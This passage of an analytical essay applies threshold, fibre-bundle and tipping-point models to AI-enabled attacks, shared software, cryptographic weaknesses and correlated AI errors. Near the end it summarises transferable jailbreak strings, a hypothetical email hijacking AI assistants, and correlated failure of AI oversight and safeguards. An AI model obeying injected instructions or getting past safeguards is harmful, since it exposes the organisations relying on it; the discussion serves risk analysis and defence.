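The calculations so far have mostly held thresholds fixed, following the sceptical premise that crossing one does not lower the others. But thresholds can be interdependent, meaning that they fall or rise when others are crossed. A shop may have no use for AI until its competitors use it to cut prices. A hospital that could have coped with an attack may fail if a neighbouring hospital also shuts down and sends over its patients.

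In models from sociology, physics and ecology, a varied population of this kind can change suddenly even if the pressure on it rises smoothly.

### A riot of a hundred and a riot of one

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers people deciding whether to join a riot. A rioter's risk of arrest falls as the riot grows, so each person has a threshold, here the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins.

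In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a demented troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

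The thresholds in the first crowd were very evenly spread, but the riot still grew all at once because people were reacting to one another. If they had been reacting to the heat instead, and each had started rioting at a different temperature, the riot would have grown gradually as the day got hotter.

Chance can also decide the outcome. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where residents' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that a crowd contains nobody willing to start a riot, and a 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody who would join a lone rioter. About half of all crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, so one crowd staying calm is poor evidence about what the next will do.

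### When one more brings in more than one

Let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r, and let rₜ be the share who have joined after t rounds. Everyone with a threshold at or below rₜ joins in the next round, so

rₜ₊₁ = F(rₜ)

and the process stops when it reaches a share at which

r = F(r)

Whether a small disturbance can restart it depends on the density of thresholds just above r. This density is the average number of people that one extra participant brings in directly. If it is 0.5, one extra participant brings in half a person, who brings in a quarter of a person, and so on, for a total of two people, counting the first. At a density of 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so an equilibrium is stable only if the density there is below 1. The same arithmetic applies to the uranium pile in Yudkowsky and Soares's example, with neutrons in place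 of people.

The density in Granovetter's first crowd is exactly 1 throughout, which is why changing one person could undo the whole riot.

More variety in thresholds can even create a jump. Granovetter also considered crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. With a standard deviation of 10, his equation gives about one rioter, and with 12 it gives about four. The number rises to about six as the standard deviation approaches 12.2, then jumps to nearly 100. The average threshold hasn't changed, but a wider bell curve has more people at its low end, and above 12.2 there are enough of them to set off nearly everyone else. If the spread keeps growing, the number of rioters gradually falls again, because more people have thresholds too high for a crowd of 100 to reach.

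When thresholds depend on one another, variation among them means that some people go first, which can lead others to follow. This complicates the sceptical argument, which treats that variation as what makes change gradual.

### A jump in a varied population

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, add an initial group who act regardless of what others do. For AI, this group could be the firms that find a system worth using even if no other firm uses it. The group's share of all firms, ρ₀, would rise smoothly with capability, while the remaining firms would wait for others to adopt.

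In one of their cases the thresholds of the people who wait follow a Beta(2,2) distribution. This is a symmetrical hump that covers the whole range from 0 to 1 and is highest in the middle. The share with thresholds at or below r is 3r² − 2r³, so the final share of participants satisfies

r = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)(3r² − 2r³)

The process stops at the lowest solution it reaches:

| Initial share | Final share |
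|---|---|
| 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 11% | 22% |
| Just over 11.1% | 100% |

When the initial share passes one ninth, the final share jumps from 25% to 100%, even though people's thresholds have not changed and have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If capability added one percentage point a month to the initial group, an observer would see fairly modest growth for eleven months and then, in the twelfth, the start of a rise to 100%.

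But interdependence does not always produce a jump. In another case that Ishikawa and Fontanari solve, the share of people with thresholds at or below r is a power of r. If that power is 2 and the initial group is a share ρ₀ of the population, the final share is ρ₀/(1 − ρ₀) until ρ₀ reaches one half. Initial groups of 10%, 25% and 40% lead to final shares of 11%, 33% and 67%, which rise to 100% without a jump as the initial group approaches half the population. The standard deviation of these thresholds is 24 points, almost the same as before, but many more people have thresholds near 100%. These people limit the chain reaction until nearly everybody has joined.

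Ruling out a jump therefore requires knowing where thresholds bunch together as well as how widely they vary. Adoption surveys don't measure how many competitors a firm would have to see using AI before it followed.

A jump in the final share can happen slowly. With an initial share of 12%, everyone eventually joins, but by my calculation participation takes 18 rounds to reach a third of the population and another 12 to reach 98%. Those 30 rounds would last seven and a half years if the adopters were firms that reconsidered once a quarter, or 30 hours if they were computer programs that responded to one another every hour. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* that change near an ecological tipping point can also be slow, so quick action may still rescue a coral reef that has already begun to collapse.

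The timing and extent of the spread can also be hard to predict. In the evacuation model of Bassett and colleagues, when people could see whether others had left but not how worried others were, they sometimes stalled, and the time at which they finally left together varied greatly. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's model, if the initial share is exactly one ninth, about half of all very large populations stall near 25% and the other half reach 100%.

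Evidence that real people follow such rules is mixed. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out what determined a woman's threshold, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when his estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more. But some of his estimates relied on facts nobody could have known in advance. Forecasters of AI adoption would probably explain less than half of the variation, since how well a job suits AI explains only part of who uses it.

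### Fibres that share a load

Targets of attack usually do not choose to fail, so a model from the physics of breaking materials fits them more closely than Granovetter's, in which people choose to join. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two models have the same structure.

A bundle of parallel fibres, each with its own strength, holds up a weight. When a fibre breaks, the survivors split its share of the weight equally, which may break more of them. *Criticality in Fiber Bundle Model* (Roy and Ray, 2014) considers strengths spread evenly around a mean of 0.5. The half-width δ is the distance from the mean to the weakest or strongest fibre, and the load is the total weight divided by the original number of fibres.

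With a half-width of 0.1, strengths run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weakest fibres break at a load of 0.4. If 1% of all the fibres break, the load on each survivor rises by about 1%, or 0.004. The strengths cover a range of only 0.2, so an extra 0.004 breaks another 2%. The load those fibres carried passes to the rest and breaks about 4% more, and the breaks keep growing until the whole bundle fails.

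With a half-width of 0.3, strengths run from 0.2 to 0.8. The first fibres break at a load of 0.2, but losing 1% of them adds only 0.002 to the load on each survivor, enough to break another third of a percent. The damage stops there until the load rises further. The dividing line is a half-width of 1/6, at which each break causes exactly one more, just as in Granovetter's first crowd. Above it, the greatest load the bundle can bear and the share of fibres still intact at that load are

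L = (0.5 + δ)² ÷ 8δ  and  n = (0.5 + δ) ÷ 4δ

| Half-width of strengths | Load at first break | Share broken before total failure | Load at total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | None | 0.40 |
| 1/6 | 0.33 | None | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | One third | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | One half | 0.25 |

Below 1/6, the whole bundle fails after the first fibre breaks. But Roy and Ray found in simulations that a finite bundle sometimes survives the first break because the next-weakest fibre happens to be a little stronger.

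A wider spread gives more warning here, but it also weakens the bundle. The bundle with a half-width of 0.3 loses a third of its fibres before it collapses, while the bundle with a half-width of 0.1 loses none. But the wider bundle fails at two-thirds of the load that the narrower one can bear, and its remaining fibres still break together. Much of the warning also comes late. At a load of 0.25 only 17% of the fibres have broken, and another 17% break as the load rises by the last 7% before the collapse.

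Without sharing, only 11% of these fibres would break at a load of 0.27, and the strongest would hold until 0.8. If the load doubled every six months, the time from the first break to the last would be a year without sharing and two and a half months with it.

According to *Can Local Stress Enhancement Induce Stability in Fracture Processes?* (2019), a bundle that shares its load equally has a single critical load at which it collapses for nearly all distributions of strength, not just evenly spread ones. The amount that has already broken by then varies. Krueger and colleagues describe very varied materials in which damage builds up gradually and no single catastrophic threshold is visible.

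The same rule can be applied to the bell curve used earlier for AI's targets, in which spread is measured in doublings. Suppose that the load doubles every six months and that every target that fails passes its load equally to the rest. The transition time then depends on the spread as follows:

| Spread of strengths | Share failed before the collapse | Transition time without sharing | Transition time with sharing |
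|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 20% | 8 months | 9 days |
| 1 doubling | 43% | 15 months | 3 months |
| 2 doublings | 80% | 31 months | 12 months |
| 4 doublings | 99% | 62 months | 42 months |

These figures treat the final collapse as instantaneous. Sharing burdens does by far the most damage when targets are alike. At a spread of four doublings, it shortens the transition by only about a third, and little is left to collapse at the end. A sceptic could therefore accept that targets share burdens and still expect gradual effects if the targets differ enormously. Adopters may well differ that much, but targets of attack may not.

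The kind of variety matters as well as the amount. In *Disorder induced brittle to quasi-brittle transition in fiber bundles*, Karpas and Kun (2011) give every fibre the same strength but vary the stiffness, so that stiffer fibres carry more of the load. If stiffness is spread evenly over any range, the whole bundle collapses as soon as the first fibre breaks. Smaller breaks come before the collapse only if very stiff fibres are rare enough. A bundle with two types of fibre is also always weaker than a bundle with one. The nearest equivalent among organisations is a difference in how much load each one carries, as between a regional hospital and a village clinic, rather than in how much each could bear.

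In some bundles, a broken fibre's neighbours take all of its load. The review *Failure Processes in Elastic Fiber Bundles* (Pradhan, Hansen and Chakrabarti, 2008) describes how a burst of breaks then grows outwards from one initial failure, and very large bursts are much rarer than when all surviving fibres share the load equally. Damage to one part of such a bundle is a good indicator of the danger to nearby fibres but a poor indicator of the strength of distant ones.

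### Patches that support one another

Ecologists have tested a nearly identical version of the sceptical argument. Many ecosystems can exist in two states. A shallow lake, for example, can be clear and full of plants or murky with algae, and too many nutrients can tip it from clear to murky. Real landscapes vary from place to place, so it seems reasonable to expect different places to tip at different times and the landscape as a whole to change gradually.

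Egbert van Nes and Marten Scheffer examined this idea in *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems* (2005). They used three models, each with a row of patches that differed in a property such as soil fertility or water level, and slowly raised the stress on the whole row. When almost nothing moved between patches, each patch tipped at its own level of stress and the total changed gradually, as expected from the sceptical argument.

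When the patches were linked, the response depended on how the differences among them were arranged. If the differences were scattered at random, the response remained "surprisingly catastrophic". If conditions changed steadily from one end of the row to the other, the response was gradual, although the first patch to tip caused its neighbours to tip in turn.

Averaging probably explains the contrast. Where strong and weak patches are mixed, the strong ones support the weak ones beside them, so they all behave like an average patch and tip at about the same time. On a steady gradient, neighbouring patches are already similar, so links between them remove less of the variety. Sharing opinions had a similar effect in the evacuation model.

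When van Nes and Scheffer reduced the stress again, even an isolated patch stayed in its new state until the stress had fallen well below the level at which the patch had tipped. Gradual change gives people time to react, but if they react by reducing the cause, they may have to reduce it far below the level at which the trouble began.

Other ecologists are more optimistic about variety. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2021), in *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, find that a varied system can tip only in part, leaving one region in the new state and another in the old one, with a stable boundary between them, like the edge of the polar ice. *Rethinking tipping points in spatial ecosystems* (2023) describes mixtures of savanna and forest that remain stable far beyond the point where a model without geography predicts the whole area will tip.

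These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bastiaansen and colleagues assume that conditions change fairly gradually from one spot to the next, which excludes the random variation that produced van Nes and Scheffer's most sudden shifts. They also find that partial tipping disappears when exchange is strong relative to the size of the system, because there is no room for a boundary between the two states. Variety therefore protects best against sudden, system-wide tipping when the system is large, its links are weak, and neighbours resemble each other.

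Many links between organisations mix strong and weak security in a way that looks more like the random scatter than the steady gradient. A bank with excellent security may exchange files every day with a small contractor that has almost none, and a hospital may depend on both a giant software company and a local laundry.

### How connections hide the danger

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) explain in *Anticipating critical transitions* that a network tends to change gradually when its parts are different and loosely connected. If the parts are alike and closely connected, the network tends to resist change until stress reaches a critical level, and then all of it shifts at once.

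Connections within a system are dangerous partly because they repair local damage, which makes the system look robust. Organisms from nearby reefs help a damaged coral reef recover, and the wider financial system can rescue a single bank. Caribbean reefs repeatedly recovered from devastating storms, and people considered them highly resilient until the 1980s, when an outbreak of disease among sea urchins led to a sudden large-scale collapse. The connections that had repaired local damage could not repair damage this widespread.

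This affects what we can conclude from past attacks. If hospitals have always recovered from break-ins, that might be because each one can withstand a great deal, or because neighbouring hospitals took its patients and outside specialists restored its computers. The first kind of resilience would survive a wave of simultaneous attacks, but the second might not. How useful early failures are as warnings depends partly on how well people could tell the two apart in advance.

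The speed at which stress builds can matter as much as its total amount. Hastings and colleagues describe ecosystems that survive a slow change in conditions but tip when the same change happens quickly, because they have no time to adjust. If organisations behave likewise, a faster rise in AI capability would compress the same sequence of failures into less time and could also cause failures that a slower rise would have avoided.

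### Where AI might resemble these models

Researchers built these models for crowds, materials and ecosystems, so applying them to AI is an analogy. Krueger and colleagues report that early studies of American neighbourhoods, where white residents left as the share of black residents grew, found no universal tipping point. Later studies found tipping points that differed between cities and were linked to racial attitudes, which changed over time. A model can therefore describe the right mechanism without giving a threshold that holds everywhere.

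Granovetter's model fits adoption best when adopters compete. A law firm may see little benefit in AI until rivals use it to halve their fees, after which going without it becomes expensive. AI developers may face similar pressure to spend less time testing a model before releasing it. By the density rule, adoption can run away only if, at some stage, each new adopter pushes more than one other over its threshold.

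So far there is no clear sign of this in the national figures, where AI use among American firms has risen only gradually. A gradual rise is consistent with a density below 1, but also with the slow early rounds of a runaway. Peer effects certainly exist for other technologies. Krueger and colleagues cite data from California in which each additional rooftop solar installation raises the probability of another by close to one percentage point. But applying the density rule would require the total number of later installations that each one causes.

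Competition can also make each adoption raise the thresholds of the remaining firms. The first firm to cut its costs with AI may win customers from all its rivals, while the tenth gains very little because prices have already fallen. In that case, adoption is spread over a longer time. Granovetter's model leaves out people who join a crowd when it is small and avoid it when it is large, like diners who distrust an empty restaurant but won't queue for a full one. He notes that such people can make the size of the crowd swing back and forth instead of settling.

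Break-ins that lead to other break-ins follow the density rule more directly. An attacker who gets into one company may find passwords or trusted connections that open others. If each breach leads to 0.5 further breaches on average, the total is twice the number of original breaches. If AI raised that figure to 0.9, by letting attackers try every stolen password at once, the total would be ten times the original number. Harm would grow fivefold even if attackers could breach no more organisations directly than before. A further small rise could start a chain that, unless defenders intervened, would stop only when targets ran short. Defenders can lower the figure by noticing early breaches and changing their passwords.

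Defenders who share staff resemble the fibre bundle. Many organisations have no security team of their own and call in outside specialists after an attack. When several call at once, each waits longer, and some that would have recovered in days may take weeks. Hospitals share a load more literally, because when one closes, its patients have to go to others.

Unlike fibres, organisations can shed some of the load instead of passing it all on. A hospital can postpone routine operations, and specialists can work on the most urgent cases first. Most organisations also recover after they fail, which broken fibres cannot do. The analogy is therefore weak for attacks spread over a year and much stronger for attacks in a single week, when there is no time to recover before the next failure. AI could strengthen the analogy by letting attackers hit many targets together, and weaken it by doing some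 of the specialists' work.

Power grids, telephone networks and payment systems are more like the linked patches. A region short of electricity can import it from its neighbours, which prevents many small blackouts, but under enough strain the lines that connect them can spread the shortage. These systems also depend on one another, since telephone masts need electricity and the engineers who repair power lines need telephones. A failure in one system can therefore lower thresholds in another that the attacker did not target.

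Organisations can fail at the same time without affecting one another. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in a street all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain, responding to the rain and not to each other. A flaw in software that many organisations use is like the rain, and it calls for a different remedy from a breach that spreads between them.

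The usual remedy for failures that spread is modularity, which means dividing a network into parts with few links between them. Scheffer and colleagues report that Andrew Haldane and Robert May recommended more modularity and diversity in finance for this reason. Dividing a network makes it more like the isolated patches, whose differences made the total change gradual. But the parts can then give one another less help, so a hospital or region that used to survive a local failure with its neighbours' support may have to face it alone.

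## Shared software and shared models

Two companies that have no dealings with each other can still fail on the same day if both run the same program. The sceptical argument depends on the thresholds having no such common cause. If they have one, the thresholds are correlated, meaning that they lie close together because the targets share a component, supplier, model or practice.

### A common part and an individual part

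To see how much correlation matters, split each threshold into a part that all targets share and a part that belongs to one target alone. For target i,

θᵢ = μ + σ(√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ)

Here μ is the expected threshold, and σ measures how uncertain we are in advance about any single target's threshold. M is the common part, such as the soundness of an operating system that everybody runs. Zᵢ is the individual part, such as the skill of one clinic's IT staff. M and Zᵢ are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between any two thresholds is ρ, which is also the share of the variance that comes from the common part.

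M has only one value in the real world. If the operating system has a serious flaw, it has that flaw for everybody. Given that value, the thresholds differ only in their individual parts, so their spread is σ√(1 − ρ) and the transition time becomes

T ≈ 2.56 × σ√(1 − ρ) ÷ r

These are the results for the earlier illustration, in which σ is two doublings and capability doubles every six months:

| Correlation ρ | Transition time | Largest share of targets crossed in any three months |
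|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 months | 10% |
| 0.5 | 22 months | 14% |
| 0.75 | 15 months | 20% |
| 0.9 | 10 months | 31% |
| 0.99 | 3 months | 79% |

Moderate correlation weakens the sceptical argument less than one might expect. When a common cause accounts for half of the targets' variance, the transition still takes 22 months, and halving the transition time requires a correlation of 0.75. Nobody has measured this correlation for the world's organisations, and it presumably differs between kinds of attack.

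This correction is easy to apply twice by mistake. If researchers tested the defences of 1,000 real organisations this week, M would be the same for all of them, so the measured spread would already be the smaller one and would need no correction. The correction is for cases where σ includes uncertainty about how strong defences are in general, as it does in most guesses about future AI attacks.

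A measured spread can also mislead because a shared flaw may let attackers bypass the defences that the researchers measured. A bank with a hundred security staff and a clinic with none differ greatly in how well they resist ordinary break-ins. If both use a remote-access program with the same hidden flaw, the effective threshold for each is the lower of its own threshold and the program's.

Suppose that organisations' own thresholds have a spread of two doublings, that 60% of organisations use the program, and that AI becomes able to exploit it two doublings below the average threshold. By that point, 16% of organisations would have become vulnerable anyway. The program's users among the other 84%, about half of all organisations, then become vulnerable all at once.

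### Smooth forecasts of sudden events

Suppose forecasters know that a flaw in a shared program will let criminals into 1,000 clinics on a single day in the next 100 days, but have no idea which day. The expected number of breached clinics is 10 after one day, 500 after 50 days and 1,000 after 100 days. The forecast rises in a straight line, but the actual number will stay at zero until the day of the attack and then jump to 1,000.

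The forecast is correct as an average, but it averages over many possible futures, and the clinics will live through only one of them. The same thing happens in the model with M and Zᵢ. Averaged over all values of M, the expected share of targets crossed at capability c is

Φ((c − μ) ÷ σ)

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that goes with the bell curve. The correlation has dropped out. The forecast therefore takes 31 months to go from 10% to 90% in every row of the table, while the real transition takes anything from 3 months to 31. At a correlation of 0.9, the real event is a ten-month rise, and most of the forecast's width is doubt about when that rise will come. Its midpoint has an 80% chance of falling somewhere within a 29-month window.

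Averaging expert opinions has the same effect. If ten experts each expect an overnight change, but each in a different year of the same decade, their average forecast rises by ten percentage points a year. Someone who sees only the average could wrongly conclude that the experts expect slow change.

So a gentle forecast curve is no evidence that the effects will be gradual. A steep forecast would be evidence of steep effects, because uncertainty about timing can only stretch an average curve. Individual scenarios would show how abrupt a forecaster expects the change to be, as would the probability that more than a fifth of organisations become vulnerable within the same three months. In the table, that probability is 0 at a correlation of 0 and 1 at a correlation of 0.9, although the two forecasts are identical.

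### Software monoculture

Security specialists worried about shared software long before they worried about AI. In September 2003, *CyberInsecurity*, by Daniel Geer and six colleagues, argued that the dominance of Microsoft's operating systems left most of the world's computers open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop whose plants are genetically alike. Among other things, they proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

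In January 2003, a worm called Slammer spread through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, six months after Microsoft had released a fix. David Moore and colleagues found that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The owners of those machines must have differed in size, budget and skill, but those differences did not matter once they had left the fix uninstalled.

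A rule like the one Geer and colleagues proposed would not necessarily reduce the average harm. Suppose that each operating system has a 10% chance per year of a disastrous flaw. If everyone uses one system, everyone has a 10% chance of being exposed together. If two systems each have half the users, and their flaws are independent, the chance that everyone is exposed in the same year falls to 1%, but the chance that exactly half are exposed is 18%. On average, 10% of users are exposed each year in both cases. Variety therefore makes total failure rarer and partial failure more common, as the argument for gradual effects requires.

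A single company gains less from variety. If it runs both systems and a flaw in either lets attackers into its network, its chance of exposure in a year rises from 10% to 19%. Companies therefore have good reasons to standardise internally, even if having different companies choose different systems would make everyone safer from a simultaneous failure.

The largest recent failure of shared software came on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects computers from intruders. Windows machines that received the update crashed. No attacker or AI was involved. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, TechTarget reports. It halted airline services and disrupted health care and government agencies. Zambia Monitor reports that it also disrupted banks, retailers, brokerages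 and rail networks.

Only a small percentage of machines crashed, but the aggregate effect also depends on how important each machine is. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, many of them large, so the crashed machines included many computers at check-in desks and in hospitals, but few in homes. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet scans to identify downtime at 759 hospitals and disruption to nearly 1,100 of their services. More than half of those services were nonclinical or impossible to classify, so the count does not mean that 759 hospitals stopped treating patients.

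According to CrowdStrike, the faulty file was available for 78 minutes. All the machines that crashed must have downloaded it in that time, so failures went from 10% to 90% of their final total in little more than an hour. The airlines, banks and hospitals affected all ran CrowdStrike's software, though they differed in almost every other respect.

Several things limited the damage. Mac and Linux computers did not crash, nor did Windows computers that ran a competitor's security software or were switched off during those 78 minutes. The fault was an accident, and CrowdStrike withdrew the file as soon as it understood the problem. An attacker with the same access would have tried to keep that access, and could have stolen or destroyed data instead of crashing computers.

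Recovery was much more gradual than failure. A computer that crashes at startup cannot download a repair, so staff had to visit many of the machines in person. After six days, CrowdStrike said that 97% of its Windows installations were running again. Organisations with more technicians, or fewer machines in remote places, presumably recovered sooner. Differences among organisations greatly affected how long the failure lasted, but not when it began.

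### One standard beneath most of the internet

Cryptography is the clearest case of a shared component. It protects bank logins, calls, chats and Wi-Fi networks, and helps secure cars and power grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Even when a company buys its phones, browsers and servers from rival suppliers, these products must use the same encryption methods to communicate with each other.

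The main public-key encryption methods in use today depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore published replacements, called post-quantum standards. The best known is ML-KEM. Although it is fairly new, most web servers and browsers already support it, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). So does SSH, which administrators use to control distant computers, and the messaging services Signal and iMessage have built it into their protocols.

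ML-KEM relies on structured lattices, regular mathematical grids with extra algebraic properties that make encryption efficient. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a method, discovered by one of its models, that would let a quantum computer solve some structured-lattice problems far faster than cryptographers had thought possible. The advantage appears only for problems much larger than those in the standards.

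Anthropic had shared the results with outside experts two weeks earlier. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's standards than older attacks, which are already far out of practical reach. The group advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, but thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards after assessing the results. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that Anthropic described the results as having no practical consequences for today's systems, but as lowering long-term confidence in structured lattices.

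No threshold had been crossed, but the estimate of one common threshold fell on the same day for everyone who relies on it. This is an example of doubt about M. The panel can't say whether later improvements will bring the attack anywhere near the real standards, but the answer will be much the same for a bank and for a teenager using Signal.

The second, more serious piece of news came on 2 December, when ONCD, NSA, and CISA, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity, announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice work, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*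 (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then stated that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, though not necessarily the same ones. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but the post-quantum standards do not share them. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

Decades without a known failure had therefore revealed little about how close the failure was. A long record across thousands of organisations provides thousands of pieces of evidence if their thresholds are independent, but closer to one if they all depend on the same piece of mathematics.

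### Why a shared weakness need not hurt everyone at once

Even so, the weaknesses have not led to sudden, general harm, and officials don't expect them to. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said he did not think criminals could exploit the discovery and that it would remain a national security matter. The cost of an attack also limits which targets are worthwhile, as it does for ordinary break-ins.

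When organisations use the same cryptography, their messages are equally hard to decrypt but still differ in value to an attacker. Suppose a shared weakness lets an attacker read one organisation's messages for $1 million. Only embassies, weapons makers and some large companies are worth that price. If the cost halves every year, it falls to about $1,000 after ten years, and smaller targets become worthwhile one group after another. Low value protects smaller targets less where breaking one key gives access to many users at once, and it would no longer protect them if someone found a cheap attack.

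Users are also at different stages of moving to the new standards. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Deadlines for the remainder are years apart. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. NIST is preparing a faster timetable, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

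This variety means that no single discovery exposes all traffic, but also that the slowest organisations may depend on weakened methods for most of a decade. Changing methods does not protect messages that somebody has already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it when they can. For those messages, the harm depends on the encryption the sender used at the time.

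Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems, because it would lack the years of planning and testing that went into the Y2K fixes for software that stored years as two digits. Ryan similarly says of the lattice results that organisations are more likely to expose data by hurriedly changing their keys and making a mistake than by leaving them alone.

A better long-term remedy is to rely on more than one method. The review group recommends hybrids, which combine schemes built on different mathematics so that an attacker must break all of them. A hybrid of two schemes therefore has the higher of their thresholds. The group also wants NIST to standardise more varied designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". But varied mathematics would not make the failures fully independent, because an AI system that became much better at mathematics in general might find weaknesses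 in several schemes within a short time, just as AI produced results on both the old and the new methods in 2026.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Training a leading AI model costs far more than copying it, so a very large number of organisations use a small number of models. Copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so a message that makes one copy ignore its instructions will tend to work on the others, even in very different organisations. Copies might also act together, which is a separate danger.

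*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, shows that sharing an algorithm can leave firms worse off even when nothing goes wrong. It models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants and rank them with either a common algorithm or their own, less accurate human judges. After one firm hires the algorithm's top-ranked applicant, the next firm to use the algorithm has to take the second-ranked one, and inherits any error in the ranking. A firm that uses its own judges brings new information. Under some conditions, every firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the others do, but the firms together end up with worse employees than if they had all used human judges.

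Majority votes provide a simpler example of the same trade-off. If three independent reviewers are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 90% of the time. If all three instead follow the same tool, which is right 85% of the time, each reviewer becomes more accurate but the majority's accuracy falls to 85%.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call such overlap outcome homogenisation. They propose measuring it by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would reject one good applicant in a thousand. If all three actually reject 20 in a thousand, the measure is 20.

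In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed more of the same people. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed, and depended on how developers had adapted the model to each task. This partly supports the sceptic, since it suggests that two products built on one model can differ in useful ways. But Connor Toups and colleagues, who studied commercial systems in 2023, found that some people received wrong results from every system on the market. When a single system improved, it mostly helped people for whom another system already gave correct results.

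Models from different companies also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company, or with the same design, had more errors in common. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

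*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar result using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike. Models used as judges also scored models similar to themselves higher, which is a problem for companies that use one AI system to check another.

These figures do not convert into a value of ρ. The 60% agreement rate measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, and it comes from exam questions rather than attacks. The figures are still evidence against the idea that an organisation gains independent protection by buying its AI from a different company. Both papers tested models that are now well behind the best. If the trend they found has continued, today's leading models share more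 errors than those did.

An older experiment, from 2023, comes closer to real attacks. Andy Zou and colleagues used small, openly available models to develop strings of text that defeat a model's safety training, then tried the same strings on commercial models. The strings succeeded on about two-thirds of test requests to Google's PaLM 2, but on only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. The same attack could defeat models from separate companies, but its success rate varied so much that the result on one model was poor evidence of the result on another.

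### Restoring variety and repairing everyone at once

Organisations that share a program or a model rarely use it in exactly the same way. They run different versions, turn features on or off, and set their own rules about what staff and software may do. Suppose two firms use the same AI assistant and a malicious email takes control of both copies. At the first firm the assistant can only read a calendar, and at the second it can pay invoices. The model fails at both firms at the same moment, but only the second loses money. If the second firm required a person to approve each payment, the attacker would have to deceive that person too.

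Layers of defence help only if they fail for different reasons. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

Even partial correlation can ruin the calculation. Suppose that in 1% of cases a shared condition defeats all ten safeguards, and that otherwise they fail independently. The chance of total failure is then about 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if the safeguards were fully independent. An eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce this risk, but one that worked half the time under the shared condition would halve it.

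Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions in which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a developer unwilling to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that many of the conditions affect several techniques, though the techniques vary notably. Their analysis is theoretical, and nobody knows how often these conditions will arise. Still, it gives a reason to prefer a safeguard that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is somewhat less reliable than one that fails when they do.

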